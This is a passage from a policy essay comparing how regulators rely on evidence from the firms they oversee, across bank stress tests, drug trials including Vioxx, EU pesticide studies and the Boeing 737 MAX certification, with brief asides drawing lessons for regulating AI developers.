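The danger grows if many banks read the same document and buy the same assets whose risk the model understates. Barr calls the result a "model monoculture", in which banks manage their risks to fit the Fed's model and invest less in their own analysis. He also expects public comment to make the models steadily more lenient, because banks will object where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac likewise had reason not to challenge OFHEO's model, because it was too lenient.

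Barr calculated that the proposed changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion in all. This increase would have come from making the models less conservative, not from publishing them. According to the proposal, a change to the Fed's model of banks' revenue would largely offset it. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would draw on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

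Nobody has measured how much gaming publication would cause. Barr says the proposal admits that gaming will increase but does not estimate by how much. According to GARP's account of the dispute (2026), defenders of publication answer that examiners can watch for suspicious changes in a bank's portfolio and make it hold more capital. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on supervisors' private judgement, which the banks were complaining about.

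Barr's statement also identifies a gap in the Fed's own risk model. The test assesses each bank separately, so it leaves out *contagion*, the losses that would spread if several large banks got into trouble at once. Conservative assumptions elsewhere in the test are supposed to make up for this. Regulators, too, can exclude a grave risk from their models, and this exclusion became a matter of public debate because an official with a vote on the model described it in a written statement.

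### Where the reform stands

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that it would keep banks' buffers at their existing level until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. The 2026 test went ahead, mostly using the 2025 models. Barr dissented again, arguing in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the freeze left buffers out of date and was an early case of the stagnation he had predicted. A one-year delay is weak evidence of stagnation, though OFHEO's model shows that a temporary standstill can last a long time if nobody with influence wants to end it.

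The results released in June showed the smallest overall fall in the banks' capital since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, according to Campbell (2026) in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The fall may have been small because the banks had become safer or because the scenario was mild. Barr had said when the Fed proposed the scenario that it was at the mild end compared with earlier ones, and the result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

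On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals (Bao (鲍), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese). From 2028 the Fed will set each bank's capital buffer using the average of its two most recent stress test results. The Fed expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

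Two measures can make the tests harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss. A portfolio arranged to survive one shock may do badly in the other. And if the Fed measures banks' holdings as of a date before it publishes the scenario, banks can't rearrange those holdings to fit it. Neither measure does much to stop banks from gaming a loan model that stays public for years.

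The Fed also asked for comments on how its model of income from sources other than interest could better reflect differences between banks' businesses. Barr had warned that banks would try to influence this part of the test. Bao reports a more radical view from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel thinks stress tests are increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

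The US test both sets a binding number for a company and searches for unknown weaknesses. Appel's proposal would separate these two jobs. A binding number has to be predictable and open to challenge, or the company will reasonably call it arbitrary, but a search for unknown weaknesses works better when the company can't prepare for it. The Fed has shifted its test towards setting the binding number, which has made it somewhat worse at finding unknown weaknesses.

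### Starting from the failure

In all these tests the authorities choose the scenario, and they may choose the wrong one. SAFE's researchers, for instance, questioned whether the EU scenario for 2018, a shock that began in the United States, was the most relevant risk for European banks. A *reverse stress test* avoids this problem because the firm assumes that its business model has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure.

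A reverse stress test is attractive to a regulator worried about omissions because it requires a bank to identify in writing at least one risk that would ruin it, whereas in an ordinary test the bank can report that it would survive. The bank still chooses which risk to name, however, and may pick an event so remote that nobody would expect the bank to change its business in response.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a milder form of reverse stress test in 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026), 110 banks had to identify the geopolitical events most relevant to them that could reduce their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. A 3-point fall would leave a bank that started at 15% with 12%, which is a serious loss but far from failure.

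Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has to find a way it could lose $3 billion. It has lent $20 billion to factories that use a lot of gas, and would lose half the amount owed on any loan that defaults, so defaults on 30% of those loans would be enough. The bank then asks what could cause them, and might arrive at a war that cuts off gas supplies for a winter. By starting from the loss and looking for a cause, it may notice that it depends on one fuel, which a scenario about general unemployment would not have revealed.

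The ECB reported that most banks translated their scenarios sensibly into effects on their own risks. The summary by the Austrian regulator FMA, *ECB publishes 2026 Stress Test on Geopolitical Risks results*, adds that some banks' methods needed improvement. The Greek financial site Euro2day's *Πέρασαν οι τράπεζες το γεωπολιτικό τεστ* (2026) reports that the ECB found some banks too optimistic. Because the ECB had fixed the size of the capital loss in advance, their optimism was presumably about other things, such as how fast they would recover.

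Pielichata (2026) was less impressed, reporting in *Crisis?* in June, a little over three months after the war in Iran began, that some banks had concentrated mainly on tariffs. Failing to foresee a particular war does not prove self-interest. The ECB designed the exercise to examine how well banks analyse geopolitical risk, whereas ordinary tests measure the effect on capital, according to the announcement published by the Banque de France. Banks therefore had less to gain from a mild scenario than they would in a test that set their capital buffers. If some were still too optimistic, a lack of imagination is at least as likely a cause as a wish to hold less capital.

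One exercise, graded by the supervisor that designed it, isn't enough to establish how well firms describe what could ruin them. But it gives the ECB 110 scenarios to compare, which no single bank could provide. Its staff can look for a bank that left out an event that several similar banks thought could badly hurt them, and ask it why.

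## Drug trials and pesticide studies: the maker produces the evidence, the regulator sets the questions

A bank keeps records of its loans whether or not a regulator asks for them, but evidence about a new drug doesn't exist until somebody tests it on patients, which is slow and expensive. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually pays for these trials and runs them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug can be sold, accepts this arrangement and tries to control how the company produces its evidence. Pesticide makers also test their own products. European regulators had weaker controls over them, and two researchers in Stockholm have counted some of the studies that went missing.

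### From the protocol to the raw data

In a typical trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the new drug or a *placebo*, a dummy treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Before the trial starts, the company files a protocol with the FDA that fixes the trial's methods, including the *primary endpoint*, the outcome that determines whether the trial counts as a success. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in patients' scores on a depression questionnaire after eight weeks. Companies normally discuss the endpoint with the FDA before a large trial, because success on an endpoint the agency doesn't accept is of little use to them.

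Without a fixed endpoint, a company could measure many outcomes and report the best one. Suppose it tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes and counts an outcome as a success if chance would produce a result that good only 5% of the time. There is a 64% probability that at least one outcome will look like a success.

After the trial, the company has to report the results it got with the methods in the protocol. It also gives the FDA the raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). The FDA inspects some trial sites to verify the data, but it carries out few such inspections, according to Psaty and Kronmal (2008) in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*.

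The European Medicines Agency has traditionally worked from the company's analyses and study reports, and has asked for patient-level data only in particular cases. It has since run a pilot in which it analyses raw data itself. A reviewer who has only the company's tables can question the company's reasoning but can't analyse the patient data differently.

The FDA therefore contributes to every part of the risk model except the evidence, which the company produces. It can tell a company which harms to look for, in which patients and for how long, so it influences the list of risks and the scenarios. The company makes the first estimates, but the FDA recalculates them and decides how much harm the drug's benefits can justify.

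### The same trials in the FDA's files and in the journals

Turner and colleagues measured what these controls achieve by comparing the results the FDA held with the results doctors could read. In the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, they found 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found nothing.

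The FDA had judged a trial positive if the drug beat the placebo on the primary endpoint. Turner and colleagues called a trial questionable if the drug failed on that endpoint but succeeded on several secondary ones, or if the result was otherwise unclear.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
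|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, whereas the FDA counted 38 in 74, or 51%. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement gave the most prominence to some other, favourable result, and nine of them omitted the failed primary endpoint.

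The journals also gave doctors reason to think the drugs worked better than they did. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an *effect size*, the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, an antidepressant would improve the score by 3.3 points more than a placebo according to the journals, and by 2.5 points more according to the FDA's data.

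Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Either way, the FDA had received all 74 trials, because it can refuse to approve a drug until it has the data, whereas a journal can only turn down an article. This is encouraging for regulators who would rely on AI developers for evidence, because the companies had as strong a motive to make their products look good to the FDA as to doctors, and the FDA still got a much more accurate picture from them.

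However, the comparison covers only trials that the FDA knew about. Psaty and Kronmal point out that the agency could not identify every trial as long as companies had no duty to register them all. A law that took effect in October 2007 required companies to register most trials of new drugs.

The FDA's better information also did little for patients while it stayed in the agency's files, because doctors relied on the journals when prescribing. For the eight older drugs, Turner's group used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

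The gap has since narrowed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). They exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10.

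One drug, vilazodone, accounts for much of the selective reporting that remained. The FDA had seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, but only the manufacturer's two positive trials were published. The follow-up covered only four drugs and 15 negative trials, so it can't establish why reporting improved, but the improvement came after medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005 and after US law began to require companies to publish results.

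A company can follow its protocol and still gain an advantage from having written it. It chooses which drug to compare its own with, at what dose and in which patients. A Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies produced favourable results and conclusions more often, and standard measures of study quality, such as proper blinding, did not explain the difference. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies try to run expensive trials only on products they expect to succeed.

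### Vioxx

The best-known failure of this system involved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999 based on trials of three to six months in patients with a low risk of heart disease.

Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to test whether Vioxx caused less stomach damage than an older painkiller, naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, its editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the data they had received left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. Including them raised the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 17 to 20, compared with 4 on naproxen.

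The three cases mattered most for patients who had no existing reason to take aspirin for their hearts. In the incomplete data, these patients had 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and the article concluded that their risk differed from that of patients who did need aspirin. The true counts were 12 and 4, and the editors called the conclusion misleading. The difference between 12 and 4 could still have been due to chance, because the numbers were small.

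According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. That is a good reason to leave them out of the main analysis, since a company that could move the date could choose the one that made its drug look best. But it doesn't explain why the article failed to mention them. An internal memo shows that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. A computer disk also showed that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

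The article presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen rather than a danger of Vioxx. VIGOR could not show which explanation was right, because nobody in it took a placebo. Later studies found that naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the difference.

The FDA had the full count by early 2001 and made it public, which is how the journal's editors first learned of the three missing cases. In February it asked a committee of outside experts to consider the heart risk. Berman (2021), who draws on Merck's internal emails, argues that the committee avoided its responsibility to acknowledge the risk and that Merck knew of the danger while it promoted the drug. So the FDA's problem with VIGOR was how to interpret evidence it already had.

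#### Two counts of the same deaths

Better evidence would come from two trials in which Merck gave elderly people either Vioxx or a placebo to see whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A placebo can't protect the heart, so these trials avoided the difficulty with naproxen.

In April 2001 one of Merck's statisticians counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on the placebo. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was three times as high. In a July safety report to the FDA on the same trials, the company listed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, and concluded that they did not point to a specific increased risk.

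The two counts followed different rules. The statistician had used an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts patients in their assigned group even if they stop taking the tablets. The July report appears to have left out most deaths that came more than 14 days after a patient stopped. If a patient on Vioxx developed heart trouble in March, stopped the tablets and died in June, the statistician's analysis would include the death and the July report would not. Merck's own plan for analysing safety in these trials specified intention to treat. Leaving out later deaths is defensible, because a death long after the last tablet may have nothing to do with the drug, but the company had departed from its plan in the direction that made its drug look safer, much as the antidepressant articles had done with their endpoints.

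For an internal meeting in November 2001, Merck prepared slides that combined the two trials with a third. In the combined data, Vioxx multiplied the risk of death by about two and a half, whichever counting method was used.

The FDA had not seen these analyses, but it noticed the excess deaths in the finished trial. On 5 December it wrote to Merck, asking whether the boards overseeing the trials knew about the deaths and had considered whether continuing the other trial was ethical. Merck answered that the excess deaths were "small numeric differences" that probably reflected chance. It had not informed the hospitals' ethics boards. It also disclosed that the continuing trial had no data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that follows a trial's results and can recommend stopping it.

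The trial went on for about two more years. The FDA received the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. When Kronmal analysed the complete data for the two trials, he found 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on the placebo. Heart disease had killed 21 patients on Vioxx and 6 on the placebo.

Kronmal had access to the files because he was working for a lawyer who was suing Merck. A spokesman for Merck's legal team, quoted in Terrell Hogan's *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, called him and Psaty "people in the pay of trial lawyers". That is a reason to be careful with their judgements, such as their view that a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. But the threefold death rate doesn't depend on their judgement, because Merck's own statistician had calculated it before any of this came to court.

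Another trial, APPROVe, ended the argument. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, again comparing it with a placebo, and the results led the company to withdraw the drug in September 2004. On 7 September, its Australian subsidiary had faxed doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's effect on the heart, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. The published report on APPROVe said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of use. NEJM Clinician (2006) reported that the journal that published the study later corrected it, and that the journal's statistical consultant thought the data could not show that shorter use was safe.

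Merck had studied the risk, which also threatened its business, and withheld its most alarming analysis from the FDA for about two years. Telling the FDA plainly in 2001 that patients on Vioxx were dying at three times the normal rate would very probably have stopped the remaining Alzheimer's trial and might well have restricted sales. Yet the FDA knew enough that year to ask Merck the right question, though it had no quick way to get the answer from anyone else.

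### Sentinel

Congress addressed that weakness in the same 2007 law that extended trial registration, by ordering the FDA to build a system for tracking the safety of drugs already on sale. The system, Sentinel, uses the electronic records of health insurers and hospital groups, which keep them on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a safety question, it sends these organisations a program to run on their records, and they return the totals.

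To examine a drug like Vioxx, the FDA could compare new users of the drug with new users of naproxen, counting how many in each group went to hospital with a heart attack within a year. If each group had 100,000 people, and 600 on the drug and 300 on naproxen had heart attacks, the agency would have a strong warning without asking the manufacturer for anything.

This kind of warning is weaker evidence than a trial, because doctors, not chance, decided who took which drug. If they gave the new painkiller mainly to older patients, it would look dangerous even if it were harmless. Analysts can adjust for age, but not for something the records leave out, such as smoking. The system also can't assess a drug that isn't on sale yet, but it does give the regulator evidence from organisations that don't make the drug. AI has few equivalents of those insurers, because developers keep the usage logs.

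### Counting the pesticide studies that went missing

In the European Union, a company seeking approval for a pesticide's active ingredient submits a dossier of safety studies, which it has usually run in its own laboratory or paid another to run. One member state assesses the dossier, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) organises a review of that assessment, and the European Commission decides with the member states' support.

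Some of these studies examine whether a chemical harms the developing brain. Laboratory staff dose female rats daily during pregnancy and nursing, then examine the offspring's brains and behaviour, including their activity levels and reactions to sudden noise. EU law doesn't require such a study for every pesticide, but a company that has carried one out must include it in the dossier or justify leaving it out.

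*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) reported that the Swiss pesticide company Syngenta had sponsored a developmental neurotoxicity study on one form of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2001, and that EU regulators had never received it. To see whether the case was unusual, Mie and Rudén checked the European files against those of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also collects these studies. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) identified 35 studies that companies had sent to the EPA on substances with an available EU dossier. Nine of them (26%) were missing from the dossier, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the omissions. Bayer had sponsored three of the nine and Syngenta another three.

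Three of the missing studies affected decisions once European regulators obtained them. The clearest example is the insecticide abamectin. Syngenta's laboratory reported on it in 2005, and again in 2007 because some of the first brain measurements were unreliable. The EU approved abamectin in 2008 without seeing either report. Austria, which was assessing the substance for renewal, asked Syngenta for them between 2016 and 2018. Young rats in the studies had matured late, and EFSA used that finding to set lower limits on human exposure. When the EU renewed the approval in 2023, some existing uses, such as on apples, faced restriction or withdrawal because they might exceed the new limits.

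Mie and Rudén judged that another four studies could plausibly change a limit or a hazard classification. One had no consequences, and they knew too little about the last to assess it.

In six cases, they could also compare the laboratory's reading of a study with a regulator's. Toxicologists look for the highest dose that causes no harmful effect, and regulators commonly divide it by 100 to set a safe dose for people. In the glyphosate study, the laboratory put the harmless dose at 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The EPA noticed that the young rats were less active at that dose and put the harmless dose at 10. A limit based on the EPA's reading would be 0.10 milligrams instead of 0.25. Regulators chose a lower dose than the laboratory in four of the six cases and a higher dose in none. They needed the studies themselves to find these differences, because a summary from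 the company would not have been enough.

#### What the 26% measures

The comparison misses any study that a company kept from both regulators and covers only one type of test, so the omission rate across all pesticide studies could be higher or lower.

It also doesn't establish that companies omitted studies because of their results. Mie and Rudén did not compare the findings of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 that companies disclosed, which would be necessary to test that. They say they cannot know the companies' reasons. Brain studies were optional in Europe, so a company might have left one out along with other paperwork that only American regulators had asked for.

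Changes of ownership complicate matters further. A group of five other companies, without Syngenta, prepared the 2016 abamectin dossier. Bayer had sold the insecticide ethoprophos to AMVAC, whose renewal dossier summarised seven earlier studies of reproduction and development but left out the one on the brain. European regulators had assessed that study in 2005 and found nothing wrong with the animals' behaviour. The EPA assessed the same study that year and found abnormal activity at every dose. European regulators had therefore been missing the EPA's interpretation as well as the study. EFSA eventually adopted the EPA's conclusion, which contributed to the EU's decision in 2019 not to renew the approval.

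### The companies' defence

Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* (2023) maintains that the company always complied with the rules. Two of its three studies were unfinished when it submitted its original dossiers, and Bayer argues that the law then required it to report new information only if this suggested that the substance might no longer meet the conditions for approval. It also says that other studies in the dossiers already covered effects on the developing brain. Bayer says it told EU authorities that the study of the third substance, fenamidone, existed, and that it passed all its studies to the companies that bought the three products.

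VAN's *'Outrageous': MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023) describes a European Parliament hearing in July 2023 at which Syngenta's representative said the company had not submitted its studies because they were not mandatory and, in its judgement, contained nothing new. Claire Bury, a senior Commission official, said the omissions breached the companies' legal obligations. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, objected that his agency would probably disagree with how industry judged the relevance of studies. But Bury also said that none of the studies would have been decisive in the EU's decisions, which supports the companies on the question of harm.

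The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) takes a position between the two. Its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023) confirms that a brain study is mandatory only when other evidence suggests a problem, but says that companies should submit every study they have. BfR's assessors routinely search American reviews for studies that European regulators haven't received.

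Syngenta's argument that the study contained nothing new fails for abamectin, because EFSA based its new limits on that study. The companies may well be right about the science for some of the other substances. But they made that judgement on the regulator's behalf, about their own products, and the regulator couldn't review a judgement it didn't know about. BfR's searches of American files helped only because a different government had asked for the studies.

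### Getting at the old files

Since March 2021, EU law has required companies to notify EFSA of a new pesticide study before or when it starts. Regulators can then ask for the results of any notified study, much as a drug regulator can with a registered trial. The rule doesn't cover earlier studies, which will matter for a long time because companies seldom repeat them when they apply for renewal. Most approved substances are also not new. Of the 318 that Mie and Rudén counted, only 4 were first approved in the previous five years.

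The United States faced a similar backlog for industrial chemicals. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* describes how companies there must immediately report any new information that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA (1991) acknowledged a complaint from industry that the high fines for late reporting discouraged companies from searching their archives. A company that didn't review its old studies could hope that any unreported risks in them would go unnoticed.

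The EPA insisted that its interpretation of the duty had not changed, but it offered a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program, to companies that searched their files and handed over what they should have reported. It set deadlines to prevent stalling. Under revised terms published later in 1991, a company with a large archive could ask for more time, but the EPA would have little sympathy if the company had submitted nothing by 29 November. By 1996 the programme had led to settlements with 123 companies, according to a later EPA document. So many settlements suggest that unreported studies were common in the industry. The EPA also concluded from the programme that its guidance needed to be clearer, so some companies may honestly have been unsure what counted as a substantial risk.

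An amnesty works only if companies would otherwise risk punishment. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and paid a criminal fine of about $243 million. Mie and Rudén know of no comparable penalty for a pesticide company in the EU, where member states hold the power to punish.

They propose a way to find old studies without the companies' cooperation. Government inspectors already visit the laboratories that carry out safety tests and can see lists of the studies done there, so regulators could compare those lists with the dossiers. This would also reveal studies that no regulator has received, which a comparison with American files cannot do. EFSA staff and outside scientists have assembled a database of studies on how pesticides affect the developing brain, described in *European Food Safety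 Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies* (Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues, 2025).

Mie and Rudén's most ambitious proposal is that regulators should commission the studies themselves and charge the companies for them. A list of required studies doesn't prevent a company from designing one that is unlikely to find anything. Earlier tests of Bayer's fenamidone, for instance, had found effects on brain weight in one strain of rat. The EPA asked Bayer to use that strain in its study of the developing brain, but Bayer used a different one. The EPA could object because it had specified the strain beforehand, and it told Bayer to repeat that part of the work.

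## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard analysis left to the manufacturer

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the safety standards but let Boeing's employees judge, on its behalf, whether most of the plane's design met them. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, the plane's software forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous that software was.

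Two investigations supply most of the evidence. Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) comes from specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It examines many of the same issues and is less concerned with blame.

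### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that carried out this delegated work. Boeing paid the unit's authorised representatives, who had the power to approve designs, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. Supervisors who work inside banks, by contrast, are government employees. The FAA office that oversaw this work at Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

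Most aviation authorities delegate in this way because it gives them access to far more expertise than they have on staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation is compatible with safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA instead became less involved as work on the MAX went on. It began by delegating about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would demonstrate that the aircraft met the standards. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or about 87%.

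Boeing's procedures required representatives who had a problem to try to solve it inside the company before going to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

### MCAS

The MAX was a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the FAA requires an aircraft to handle smoothly as it approaches that point. Boeing first tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings. When those didn't solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

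The MAX had two sensors on the sides of the fuselage that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. If the reading was false, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

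Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. On the MAX, the pilots had to work out what was happening and cut the power to the stabiliser with two switches. The day before the Lion Air crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same aircraft, and a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The next crew had no such help, and didn't know what the earlier crew had done because that crew's captain had not recorded it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

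### Four seconds

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by its effects, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A hazardous failure may occur at most once in ten million flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in rarer, more extreme conditions, and neither rating required it to use a second sensor.

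Boeing's assumptions made even the limit for a hazardous failure easier to meet. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would spend only a thousandth of its time in the extreme conditions, so MCAS could misfire once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in ten million (1/10,000 × 1/1,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard approach. In its view, the FAA guidance from which Boeing took the figure was meant for choosing test flights.

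The ratings also depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed a pilot would need one second to notice the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or just over 1 degree in those four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. In ten seconds, the version that went into service would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The three-second part dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The guidance was also written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The FAA was therefore partly responsible for the estimate, which it had left unexamined for decades, much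 as OFHEO had left the parameters of its mortgage model unchanged.

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds could be too short. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. No rule required authorised representatives to report it to the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee, at least four of them knew about it, and there is no evidence that anyone told the agency.

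The same internal document recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so Boeing could argue that its assumption suited most pilots. But the crash rate depends on the slow pilots. If a sensor failure triggered MCAS once in every 100,000 flight hours, and one pilot in a hundred took ten seconds to respond, a catastrophe would occur every ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

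### A million dollars per aeroplane

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing made this a design objective and limited the extra training to 16 hours on a computer. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the training, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course.

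Boeing's staff knew that MCAS threatened that promise. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed its effect on the autopilot among the risks to the training objective. A few weeks later, the minutes of a staff meeting recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

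A risk as large as the simulator test suggested threatened Boeing's business. A catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to redesign MCAS so that one faulty sensor could not activate it. If Boeing had told the FAA how slowly a pilot might react, the agency might also have insisted on simulator training.

### What the FAA was told

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The new one also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn of the stronger version until after the Lion Air crash.

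Boeing maintains that it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times about the wider operating range of MCAS, and that FAA staff saw it working on test flights. The House Transportation Committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS and that some of its communications covered the new range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review offers an explanation that fits both accounts, which is that information about MCAS reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which signals the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

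Boeing did not update its safety assessment for the stronger version of MCAS. It reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so extending the system to low speeds added no worse danger, and that repeated activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct each of them. The first argument is plausible, since the same movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed. The second again relies on the assumption about pilots. Boeing's analysis of combined failures also considered only one case involving the angle sensors, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It never examined the full cockpit effects of false readings from a single sensor, which occurred in both crashes.

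The FAA originally kept the main safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers to approve. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it returned another for corrections and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. The FAA's files contain 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, but none is specifically about MCAS. A separate analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. The reviewers already knew about the crashes, which makes such a discovery look easier than it would have been. But they needed little hindsight to judge whether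 a specialist would have asked an obvious question about a new design.

In December 2018, about six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA did its own analysis and estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March.

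### Error or concealment

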